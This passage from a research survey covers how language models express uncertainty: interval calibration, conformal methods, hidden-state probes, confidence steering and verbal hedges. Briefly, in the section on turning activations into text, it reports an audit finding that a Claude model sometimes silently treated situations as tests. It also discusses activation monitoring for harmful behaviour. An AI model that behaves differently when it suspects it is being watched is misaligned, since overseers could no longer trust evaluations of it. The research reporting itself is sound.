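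Whether rounding is an error depends on the precision the reader expects. In an example from *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a model correctly subtracted 1,315 from 1,593 to get 278, yet accepted a citation that gave the figure as 300. That is right to the nearest hundred, but the benchmark counted it as wrong because the citation was supposed to reproduce the source's figure.

### Do models' intervals contain the right value?

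The simplest way to get an interval is to ask the model for one. The coverage of a model's intervals is the share of them that contain the right value. A well-calibrated model's 90% intervals have 90% coverage.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of rough-estimate questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, so an interval that misses is wrong about the order of magnitude. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about health, personality and jobs. Qin and Andriushchenko used 1,000 questions about future events and let the models search older news articles. *CausalDS* (2026) tested twelve models on estimating causal effects from data.

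| Test | Stated coverage | Actual coverage | After conformal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 65% on average | About 99% |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9–44%, depending on the model and its settings | Near 95% in most cases |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5–79.1%, depending on the model | – |
| *CausalDS* | 95% | 39% overall | – |

The intervals were too narrow in every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in the forecasting test, but the questions differ too much to compare models across rows. Newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors, so models released since may do better. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

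Some of the misses in Hobor and colleagues' test may come from ambiguous questions. One asks what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", and the answer depends on where "extremely high" begins. The researchers counted requests for clarification as invalid responses, although they considered such requests appropriate.

Asking a model for a higher confidence level may not make its intervals more likely to contain the true answer. On FermiEval, GPT-4o mini's 90% intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it used only part of its distribution each time, so it never reaches the tails. They raised coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% by using GPT-4o mini's token probabilities instead. This was possible because the model could give its answer as a power of ten in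 one token, whereas a number like "4.2 million" takes several.

Coverage alone would reward a model for giving absurdly wide intervals. The Winkler score, which is better when lower, also counts the width. For an interval with a stated coverage of $1-\alpha$, it is

$$\text{width} + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance by which the interval misses}$$

For an 80% interval, $2/\alpha$ is 10. If the repairs cost 4.3 million euros, the interval of 3.9 to 4.6 scores 0.7 and the interval of 0.9 to 18 scores 17.1. If they cost 7 million, the narrow interval misses by 2.4 and scores 24.7, so the wide interval scores better.

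### Correcting the intervals

Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to work out how much to widen a model's intervals. For each of these questions, Hobor and colleagues divide the error of the model's best estimate by the width of its interval. They then choose a number, $q$, so that about 95% of these ratios are no larger than $q$. For a new question, the adjusted interval extends $q$ times the original width on each side of the best estimate. If $q$ were 3, an estimate of 4.2 million with an interval of 3.9 to 4.6 million would get a new interval of 2.1 to 6.3 million.

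The corrected intervals are guaranteed to contain the right value at least 95% of the time on average, provided that the new questions are like the calibration questions. The guarantee doesn't apply to questions about bridge repairs if the calibration questions were about blood pressure. The correction can also make the intervals much wider. Hobor and colleagues had 100 questions per dataset and used 30% of the responses for calibration. With 30 ratios, their formula uses the largest one, so the worst miss determines how much to widen every other interval.

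This kind of correction multiplies every interval by the same factor, so it can't single out the ones that were too narrow. For the widths to reflect differences in uncertainty, the model itself has to give wider intervals where it has less information. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all their models did so to some extent. In Renda and colleagues' tests, a model's stated uncertainty was a good guide to its accuracy on health statistics, but not a reliable one on salaries or company finance.

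### Trading precision for confidence

A model can also express doubt by making a vaguer claim. "The repairs cost between 3.8 and 4.6 million euros" is more likely to be true than "the repairs cost 4.2 million euros". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a method for choosing how vague a claim should be, for names and places as well as numbers.

They sample 100 answers to a question and start with the most common one. Then they add the other answers step by step, nearest first. If the most common answer for the year of Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. At each step, a language model writes a claim that fits the answers included so far and excludes the rest. For the first set of repair costs, the claims might be:

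| Share of answers included | Claim |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | The repairs cost 4.2 million euros |
| 0.4 | The repairs cost between 4.1 and 4.3 million euros |
| 0.9 | The repairs cost between 3.8 and 4.6 million euros |
| 1.0 | The repairs cost millions of euros |

Calibration questions again determine how far to go. Let $\lambda$ be the share of answers that a claim must include, and $R(\lambda)$ the long-run share of the resulting claims that are false. The method looks for a $\lambda$ that satisfies

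$$\Pr\big(R(\lambda) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate that the developer will accept and $\alpha$ is the risk that the calibration questions were unrepresentative by chance. Suppose a developer accepts 20% false claims and a 10% risk. If 75 of 500 calibration claims are false at some $\lambda$, the long-run rate is very probably below 20%, and that $\lambda$ passes. If 95 are false, the rate could easily be above 20%, so the claims have to be vaguer.

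The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same population as the calibration questions, that the model and the sampling stay the same, and that the grader marks claims correctly. It limits only the average error rate, so claims about obscure bridges could be wrong far more than 20% of the time. Some error rates may also be impossible to achieve, because even the vaguest claim can be false if the right answer is missing from all 100 samples.

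On SimpleQA, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's rewritten claims stayed within the guaranteed range. Jiang and colleagues also report that this small model became more accurate than GPT-4o, but their grader didn't penalise vague answers, whereas GPT-4o's 38.2% accuracy was for specific ones. Simply asking the model to be less specific worked poorly because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

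The loss of information can be severe. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the method's rewriting. The model changed the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994 to say that he was born "in the year 1994". When they asked for more confidence, it changed the date to "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". Many readers could still use the year, but they would learn almost nothing from the last version.

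A range alone also leaves out the value the model rated most likely. "About 4.2 million euros, with an 80% interval of 3.9 to 4.6 million" includes it, and the report described earlier can hold the value, the interval and the unit. It should also state how often the model's 80% intervals contain the true value on similar questions, because that may be much less than 80% of the time.

A vague answer is reasonable when a model recalls a figure poorly, but it can hide the other causes of uncertainty. In the table above, one answer with a misplaced decimal point is enough to turn a fairly precise range into "millions of euros", when it would have been better to check that answer. If the user didn't specify which repairs they meant, "between 1.1 and 4.2 million euros" would be true of both the pier and the whole bridge, but asking the user would have led to an exact figure.

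## Can the source be read from inside the model?

A model carries out billions of calculations before it writes "4.2 million euros". One model may have stored the cost of the Ostrel repairs only weakly, while another has stored two costs and answers according to one reading of the question. Both may write the same figure, but the intermediate results of their calculations could differ. Anyone with access to a model's weights can record these results and look for the difference.

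### Four places to look

A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 9B, for example, has 42. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. These components don't replace the vector. Each adds an update to it:

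$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention updates} + \text{feed-forward update}$$

The hidden state $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a raw score for each token, then converts these scores into token probabilities.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* distinguishes four places where a method can look for uncertainty:

| Place | What a researcher records | What the next step discards |
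|---|---|---|
| Component updates | The vector that each attention head or feed-forward network adds | Which component added what |
| Hidden states | The running total of those updates | The overall length of the vector |
| Token probabilities | The chance of each possible next token | Differences in wording |
| Meanings | The chance of each distinct answer | – |

Each row determines the one below it but cannot be recovered from it. If one component adds 3 to a number in the vector and another subtracts 1, the total is 2, just as if both had added 1. Likewise, nobody can recover the separate probabilities of "4.2 million" and "4,200,000" from their total.

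The meanings of the answers are enough to judge whether the cost is right, because that doesn't depend on how the model writes it. Identifying the source of the uncertainty may also require the lost information. Tomov and colleagues' impossibility proof covers scores computed from the model's distribution over answers, and hidden states contain more than that distribution. For example, a request for a desert animal and a question about an unknown date can produce the same spread of answers from very different hidden states.

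Hidden states can also fail to reveal that an answer is false. If a model learned a false repair cost from a convincing web page, its hidden state may look just like the one for a true cost.

### How much is lost?

The researchers tested whether the information needed to predict a right answer really shrinks from one place to the next. They trained probes on four sets of features from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first set described only the meanings of a model's main answer and 20 samples. The second added token probabilities, the third hidden states and the fourth component updates. These are AUROC values for two of the models:

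| Features available to the probe | TriviaQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| And token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| And hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| And component updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 |

The order is weak evidence, because each probe had all the features of the one before it, and an ideal learner never does worse with more features. The size of the gains is more informative. The largest improvement over meanings alone was only 0.043, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single letter, no model gained more than about 0.01.

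Hidden states helped most with detecting confident mistakes, which sampling is worst at catching. But a probe of this kind predicts only whether an answer is wrong. If it flagged the repair cost as probably wrong, the user still wouldn't know whether to search the archives or reword the question.

### Which uncertain words could a larger model predict?

To train a probe for the source of uncertainty, researchers need examples labelled with their source. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a larger model to get these labels. For example, a small model may be unsure what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in". If a larger model is sure that the answer is Sweden, the small model's uncertainty probably comes from a knowledge gap. After "Vänern is", both models are unsure, because many continuations are reasonable.

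They applied this idea to Wikipedia articles written after the models' training. They picked tokens where LLaMA 7B had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. If LLaMA 30B had an entropy close to zero at the same point, they labelled the uncertainty epistemic. If its entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled it aleatoric. They left out the cases in between. The probe's task was to predict the label from LLaMA 7B's hidden state alone.

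A probe could do well on this task by using two shortcuts. One is the small model's entropy, since large and small models tend to be uncertain in the same places. The other is the preceding token, since almost any model is uncertain after a full stop. Ahdritz and colleagues removed most of the first shortcut by keeping the small model's entropy within a narrow band. They balanced the two labels for each preceding token to remove the second.

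| Method | Test text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold on the small model's entropy | Wikipedia | 0.54 |
| The same after fine-tuning on the large model's predictions | Wikipedia | 0.63 |
| Ensemble of 14 fine-tuned copies | Wikipedia | 0.64 |
| Probe trained on Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 0.94 |
| Probe trained on Wikipedia | Stack Exchange posts | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on Wikipedia | Computer code | 0.82 |
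| Probe trained on Wikipedia | European Parliament debates | 0.79 |

The probe did far better than the baselines, and it still worked on text very unlike its training data. A probe that had only memorised typical Wikipedia phrases should have done much worse on code. The low score for the 14 copies also fits the results of Taparia and colleagues, who tried to detect knowledge gaps using slightly different copies of one model and failed.

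The 0.94 overstates how well the probe would work in practice. When Ahdritz and colleagues put the intermediate cases back, accuracy for LLaMA 7B paired with LLaMA 65B fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The test sets also contained equal numbers of both labels, unlike ordinary text. Suppose a probe catches 80% of knowledge gaps and wrongly flags 20% of other uncertain tokens. In a balanced test, 80% of its flags are correct. If only one uncertain token in ten is a knowledge gap, that falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%.

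A more basic problem is that the labels treat a fact as knowable only if a particular larger model knew it. If neither model knows what the Ostrel repairs cost, both will be uncertain, and the label will be "aleatoric" even though the city's accounts contain the answer. Obscure facts, which users most need to check, are the most likely to get the wrong label.

### Offering the model a hint

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no trained probe and relies on a language model's ability to pick up information from its prompt. If the model has learned that a question has one answer but not what that answer is, it should adopt one that appears in the prompt. If many continuations are reasonable, seeing one of them should barely change the model's predictions.

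In Ahdritz and colleagues' illustration, a model completing "Vänern is the largest lake in" gives Sweden and Norway a probability of 0.4 each and Europe 0.2. When they put the sentence completed with "Sweden" before the prompt, as if it came from a separate document, the probability of Sweden rises to 0.9 and the entropy falls from 1.05 to 0.39 nats. The false hint "Norway" works equally well, so the test measures whether the model will adopt a suggested answer, correct or not.

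They repeated this for each of the model's top candidates and used the lowest resulting entropy as the score. For LLaMA 7B with labels from LLaMA 30B, this score had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the original entropy. The test failed for Pythia, another family of models, where its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54. Pythia seems to repeat what is in its prompt regardless of which kind of uncertainty it has.

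### Why a model misreads a document

Even when a supplied document contains the answer, a model can get it wrong by relying on its memory instead or by misunderstanding the document. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to find directions in the hidden states that correspond to these failures.

They start, like Tomov and colleagues, from the divergence between the model's distribution and the true one. Since the true distribution is unknown, they substitute the same model with the best possible instructions. If $h$ is the model's last hidden state, $h^*$ is the one it would have with those instructions, and $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, then

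$$\text{divergence} \le 2\,\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h^* - h\rVert$$

Two hidden states that are close together therefore can't give very different predictions. The substitution works better for questions about a document than for questions the model must answer from memory, because one set of instructions can tell a model to read carefully but can't supply every fact the model never learned.

Nobody knows the best instructions either, so Bakman and colleagues guessed three properties that the model might lack and found a direction for each by comparing pairs of prompts:

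- For context reliance, they told the model to "look at the context" in one run and to "use your own knowledge" in the other.
- For context comprehension, they added the right answer to the document in one run and left it out of the other.
- For honesty, they told the model to be honest in one run and to be a liar in the other.

For each property, they subtracted one run's hidden states from the other's and took the main direction of the differences over many examples. The score for a new answer is a weighted sum of how far its hidden states point in the three directions. They used 256 questions with marked answers to choose the layers and weights. Scoring an answer then takes three short multiplications and no extra samples.

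They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on scientific papers, Wikipedia passages and stories. The method had a higher PRR than semantic entropy in eight of the nine combinations, and a higher PRR than an ordinary probe for right and wrong answers in seven. Mistral 7B on stories, many of them very long, was an exception in both comparisons, with a PRR of only 0.385. Three random directions did worse every time, with PRRs from 0.04 to 0.35, so the choice of directions matters.

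These results show that the directions predict mistakes. They don't show that a low value for context reliance means the model ignored the document. Here are the PRR values for each direction alone, on the same set of questions about scientific papers:

| Direction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.620 | 0.514 | 0.529 |
| Context reliance | 0.436 | 0.607 | 0.425 |
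| Context comprehension | 0.596 | 0.274 | 0.335 |

Mistral may really ignore documents more often than the other two models do. But Bakman and colleagues attribute the changes in which direction performed best to chance, because they extracted the directions from so few examples. On stories, Llama's context reliance had a PRR of −0.169, worse than rejecting answers at random.

A direct test would create each failure on purpose. For example, if a document gives the repair cost as 4.2 million euros and the model has memorised 1.1 million, an answer of 1.1 million shows that it relied on memory. The context-reliance direction should detect that case, and the comprehension direction should detect a wrong answer caused by a confusing passage.

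### Reading a signal and using it

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain some information, but the model may not use it. Hidden states also record the question's wording, so a probe trained on the matched triplets from *Why Don't You Know?* might learn only that "Name one of" goes with several valid answers. It would score well, but a program could find those words without looking inside the model. A fair test should therefore compare the probe with a classifier given only the question's text.

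To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see what happens. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this to learn where a model's estimate of its own knowledge comes from. They first had each model answer each question 32 times. Then they trained a "probability that I know" probe to predict the share of right answers from the last layer's hidden state before the model had written anything.

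The researchers' main method was causal tracing, which runs a model three times on the same question. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace the vectors for the question's subject with zeros. The third repeats the second but restores one hidden state from the normal run. If the right answer comes back, that hidden state carried information the model needed.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.80 in the normal run and 0.10 after the erasure, while the probe's output falls from 0.90 to 0.30. Restoring one hidden state brings the answer's probability halfway back, to 0.45. If the probe depends on the same parts of the model, its output should also come halfway back, to 0.60.

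Across eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and a sample of 100 factual questions, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in the results in most cases. Shuffling the locations at random almost never produced as good a fit. Some agreement is unsurprising, because the answer and the probe's output both come from the model's last layer, but they could have depended on different information in that layer.

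Teplica and colleagues also switched off whole components by setting their output to zero. Components that mattered for accuracy tended to matter for the probe too. The relationship was looser, explaining a median of 33% of the variation, but it was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. The method may account for part of the looseness, since switching off an early layer can stop a model from writing sensible text.

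The signal that a model knows an answer therefore seems to come largely from the process of finding it, rather than from a separate check afterwards. That would help explain why such probes miss confident mistakes. When a model finds a wrong answer easily, a probe that depends on the same process may classify the answer as known.

### Do models act on their confidence?

The researchers added the probe in that experiment themselves, so the result leaves open whether the model itself uses the signal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied a model's choice to answer or abstain, which should depend on its confidence. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options per question and added a fifth for abstaining. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every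 question had one.

They then changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where the preference was weak. They subtracted the weak group's average hidden state from the strong group's to get a "high confidence" direction. They added a small amount of this direction, or its reverse, while the model worked on 500 other questions.

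| | Strongest push towards low confidence | No change | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions where the model abstained | 66.5% | 28.2% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 59.2% | – | 53.7% |

The effect on behaviour is large, but its interpretation is less certain. Kumaran and colleagues built the direction from the gap between confidence in an answer and confidence in abstaining, so the direction may partly encode the decision to abstain. Using a statistical analysis, they attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But the model picks the option with the highest probability, so a shift in those probabilities is almost the same as the decision.

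Kumaran and colleagues found better evidence in GPT-4o. They measured its confidence when it couldn't abstain, then gave it the option in a separate run. The earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its topic and phrasing, or how easily a search could find relevant text. This result is only a correlation, but the confidence measurement can't have included a decision to abstain. Together with the steering experiment, it is good evidence that models act on something like confidence.

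Models don't act on their confidence very precisely. When told to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. But when its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

The signal is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right, at least in Gemma. Steering the model from the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one made it answer an additional 59.5% of the questions. If steering didn't change the accuracy of its other answers, about 51% of the additional ones were right, compared with 59% of those it gave even when steered towards low confidence.

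Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's hidden state just before it answered. These explained 58% of the variation in its token-based confidence and 39% of the variation in the confidence it stated when asked. The two kinds of confidence were only loosely correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4 across the four models tested), but both helped predict abstention. The hidden state may therefore contain at least two partly separate confidence signals. Neither corresponds to a particular source of uncertainty, since an unclear question and a forgotten fact could each lower both.

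### Turning activations into text

A probe can find only what its designers trained it to find. Some newer tools instead describe a hidden state in words, which might reveal a reason for uncertainty that nobody had listed in advance.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. The first writes a description of a hidden state, and the second tries to rebuild that state from the description alone. Training rewards closer matches, so the first copy learns to write descriptions that preserve information. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output.

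These findings are about auditing and aren't direct evidence that the method can recover a reason for uncertainty. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description such as "unsure which repairs the user means" could be plausible but wrong. One could test this description by specifying the repairs in the question and seeing whether the phrase disappears while descriptions of other doubts remain.

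A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words linked to the concepts in a hidden state by estimating how small changes in a middle layer would affect the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present it as preliminary. For the repair question, a researcher could check whether both "pier" and "bridge" appear in the middle layers before the model writes a figure. If only "bridge" appears, the model may never have represented the other reading, in which case there would be no ambiguity signal to find.

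Anthropic now puts more of its interpretability research into tools for immediate safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives as one reason that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. This monitoring is meant to catch harmful behaviour, where a single miss can be serious. A tool that only suggests what a user should check could be useful even if it were less reliable, provided the system presents its output as a clue.

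### Which sources have an internal signal?

The evidence differs greatly between sources:

| Source | Evidence of an internal signal | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Good: probes predict failed recall and words that a larger model would know | Correct labels for facts that the larger model doesn't know either |
| Several valid continuations | Moderate: the same probes separate them from knowledge gaps | Tests on whole answers instead of single tokens |
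| Misuse of a supplied document | Weak: directions meant to capture it predict mistakes | Tests where the cause of the mistake is known |
| Input ambiguity | None from these experiments | Tests that compare readings of the same question |
| Decoding randomness | None to find | – |

Decoding randomness can't be read from inside the model because the program draws each token after the network has computed the probabilities. Hidden states can show how spread out those probabilities are, but not which token the program will draw. Whoever runs the model sets the temperature, so they don't need a probe to identify this source of uncertainty.

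Input ambiguity is the most important gap, because the model should respond to it by asking the user a question, and sampling often misses it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used an estimate of ambiguity to improve error prediction, but better error prediction doesn't show that a model represents two readings. To test for that, researchers could find the direction that separates "What did it cost to repair the pier?" from the same question about the whole bridge, and add it while the model answers the vague version. If the answer changed from 4.2 to 1.1 million euros, the experiment would show where the model represents the choice of reading, and researchers could probe there for signs that the choice was close.

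## Can a model say in words why it is uncertain?

Probes need access to a model's weights, which most users don't have, but users can ask the model how sure it is and why. A model that has just written that the Ostrel repairs cost 4.2 million euros will nearly always give a fluent reply to that question.

The reply has to meet three separate demands. The degree of doubt should match the model's behaviour, for example how often it gives another figure when asked again. The stated reason should be what actually lowers its confidence, and the reader should understand the reply as intended. Suppose the model gives 4.2 million in only 17% of its answers, because it never learned the figure:

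| Reply | Degree | Reason | Clear to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm about 17% sure, because newspapers gave different costs." | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| "It cost 4.2 million, though I never learned the official figure." | Too sure | Right | Yes |
| "I don't know the figure, but 4.2 million is a possibility." | Hard to judge | Right | No, "a possibility" could mean 5% or 50% |

### Do hedges match the model's behaviour?

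Models seldom hedge unless prompted to. *MetaFaith* (2025) measured how closely the decisiveness of a model's answers matches the consistency of its sampled answers, on a scale where random decisiveness would score 0.5. Without a prompt about uncertainty, every model scored close to 0.5 or lower, and many answers sounded fully certain even when the samples disagreed. Asking models to hedge where appropriate raised scores by up to 0.2.

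In these comparisons, hedges are given the meaning people would give them. But a model could use "perhaps" in its own way and still be informative. If "perhaps" always accompanied claims that the model repeats 90% of the time, users could learn to read it as 90%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each sentence, they measured confidence as the share of newly sampled answers that did not contradict it. They defined a hedge's meaning for a model as the average confidence of all the model's sentences containing that hedge.

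Within one dataset, these meanings were fairly stable. Predicting a new sentence's confidence from its hedge gave an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the meanings came from a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

The hedges also differed little from one another. GPT-5's had a relative spread of 0.16, so if their average confidence were 0.8, the typical distance from that average would be about 0.13. Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the smallest prediction errors, but its hedges had a relative spread of just 0.08. They may have been easy to predict because they all expressed nearly the same level of confidence.

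Models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across datasets when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a category of its own. For Qwen3 32B, the rank correlation was 0.88 with that category and 0.27 without it. A hedge from this model therefore shows that it is less sure than usual, but the choice between "probably" and "perhaps" adds little information.

One weakness is that this confidence measure penalises only contradictions. For scoring claims, Bouchard and colleagues found that counting support worked better.

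### Training a model to state its confidence

Matching the model's own consistency is also a different goal from matching the truth. A model that repeats a false cost in every sample and sounds certain about it passes Liu and Cohan's test. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, instead trained models to match their actual accuracy, using reinforcement learning. After its reasoning and answer, the model states a confidence $p$. It gets a reward of $2p - p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is $q$, the average reward is

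$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2$$

which is highest when $p = q$. With a 17% chance of being right, stating 17% earns 0.03 on average, while stating 90% loses 0.50.

They compared this training with simpler methods on factual questions:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
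| Rescaling confidence afterwards | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Training on examples of suitable confidence | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the table alone doesn't show that the trained model can do this. Another test does show it. The model was right 35.8% of the time in that test, and stating 35.8% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230. The trained model scored 0.166 (lower is better).

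Guo, Gu and colleagues also looked at what the training changed inside the model. Its token probabilities shifted almost entirely at the digits of the confidence score, and a measure of similarity between the hidden states before and after training stayed near its maximum in every layer. The researchers conclude that the original model already had a weak confidence signal and that training taught the model to report it. This fits the evidence from probes, although similar hidden states don't prove that the model uses the same signal.

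In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to write a special marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, using it earns a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%.

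The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six datasets. Here the hidden states in the later layers changed substantially, so this behaviour seems to require more than reporting an existing signal. Accuracy also rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the whole gain could come from better formatting, since the share of responses with a final answer in the required format rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

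Neither kind of training teaches the model to say why it is uncertain. The marker shows where in its reasoning it is uncertain, and the percentage applies to the whole answer. The paper divides wrong answers into "epistemic" and "aleatoric", but its first definition of these terms depends only on whether the model's confidence is above or below 50%. By that definition, a model that guesses the repair cost wrong and reports 17% confidence has made an aleatoric error, even though it erred because it lacked knowledge.

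### Summarising the possible answers

A model could also describe the alternatives. The sampled answers to why the Ostrel Bridge closed were split 60/30/10, so a good summary would be "probably because it was unsafe, possibly because of a lack of traffic, and less likely because of an ownership dispute".

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) checks whether such a summary matches what the model would answer if sampled repeatedly. The method takes a new answer from the model, such as "The bridge closed because it was unsafe", and hides one word. A second model predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the summary preserves the information in the samples, the two predictions should be the same. A summary that mentioned only safety would make "unsafe" look almost certain, while the samples would make it about 60%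 likely. The SelfReflect score is the average distance between the two predictions, so lower is better.

In 93% of pairs, the score was higher for a good summary than for one that left out some possibilities and details. It also agreed with the majority of human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.69 compared with 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues then asked models to summarise their own possible answers to 3,000 factual questions. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000:

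| Model | Ordinary single answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of ten sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |

Asking a model to summarize its possible answers mostly gave a worse result than an ordinary answer that mentioned no alternatives. Showing the model ten of its own sampled answers first helped all but the two smallest of the 16 models compared. With this method, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote summaries about as good as those people wrote from the samples. Generating a summary this way took a little over twice as long as generating a single answer.

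Part of the problem is that models describe uncertainty that their sampled answers don't show. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time to 71% of the questions, and the ideal summary for those is a single answer. Qwen 2.5 72B's reasoned summaries listed several possibilities for 67% of the questions on which its samples agreed, and for 85% of those on which they differed. The summaries therefore reflected the model's uncertainty slightly, but too little to be a useful guide.

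The reasoned summaries could still help a user who wants candidate answers to check. The right answer appeared in 74% of them, compared with 71% of the single answers.

Fine-tuning Qwen 3 8B on 10,000 good summaries improved its summaries only for the questions it had trained on, but Guo, Gu and colleagues succeeded in training models to state a percentage. Stating a percentage requires only one signal from the hidden state, while a summary requires every likely alternative and its probability. The training methods also differed, and reinforcement learning might work better for summaries than imitation did. The models in these experiments are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

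Even a perfect summary of the alternatives may not explain where the uncertainty comes from. One way to investigate further is to have a second model diagnose the disagreement, as Nan and colleagues did.

### Why a stated reason may be invented

Suppose the user asks why the model is unsure about the cost, and it replies that newspapers reported different figures, although it has never seen any figure. The reply is still likely text, because people often explain doubtful costs by pointing to conflicting reports. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer, one token at a time, and nothing in that process requires it to describe what lowered its confidence. The user may then look for newspaper reports that don't exist instead of checking the city's accounts, which would have settled the matter.

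A true explanation can also be uninformative. If a model says it is uncertain because "the figure is obscure", that would be a good guess for nearly any model. The central finding of *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is that models' statements about themselves are generic. To address this, the paper includes a training set with questions about how far a model's behaviour departs from that of a typical model. An explanation of uncertainty should likewise predict something about the particular model's doubt that a generic explanation would not.

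### Tying the explanation to the evidence

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, try to prevent invented reasons by first finding conflicts in the text that the model reads. Their method, CLUE, applies when a model judges whether two pieces of evidence support a claim, refute it or do neither:

1. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts.
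2. It finds pairs of phrases that the model links strongly, using the attention head in the last layer that matters most to the verdict. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. It gives the three strongest pairs to the model and asks for an explanation of the uncertainty. A second version also steers the model while it writes, by sharply reducing the attention that 100 heads pay to all other words.

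If one article said the bridge repairs cost 4.2 million euros and another said 5.0 million, CLUE should link the two figures, label them as disagreeing and produce an explanation that mentions both.

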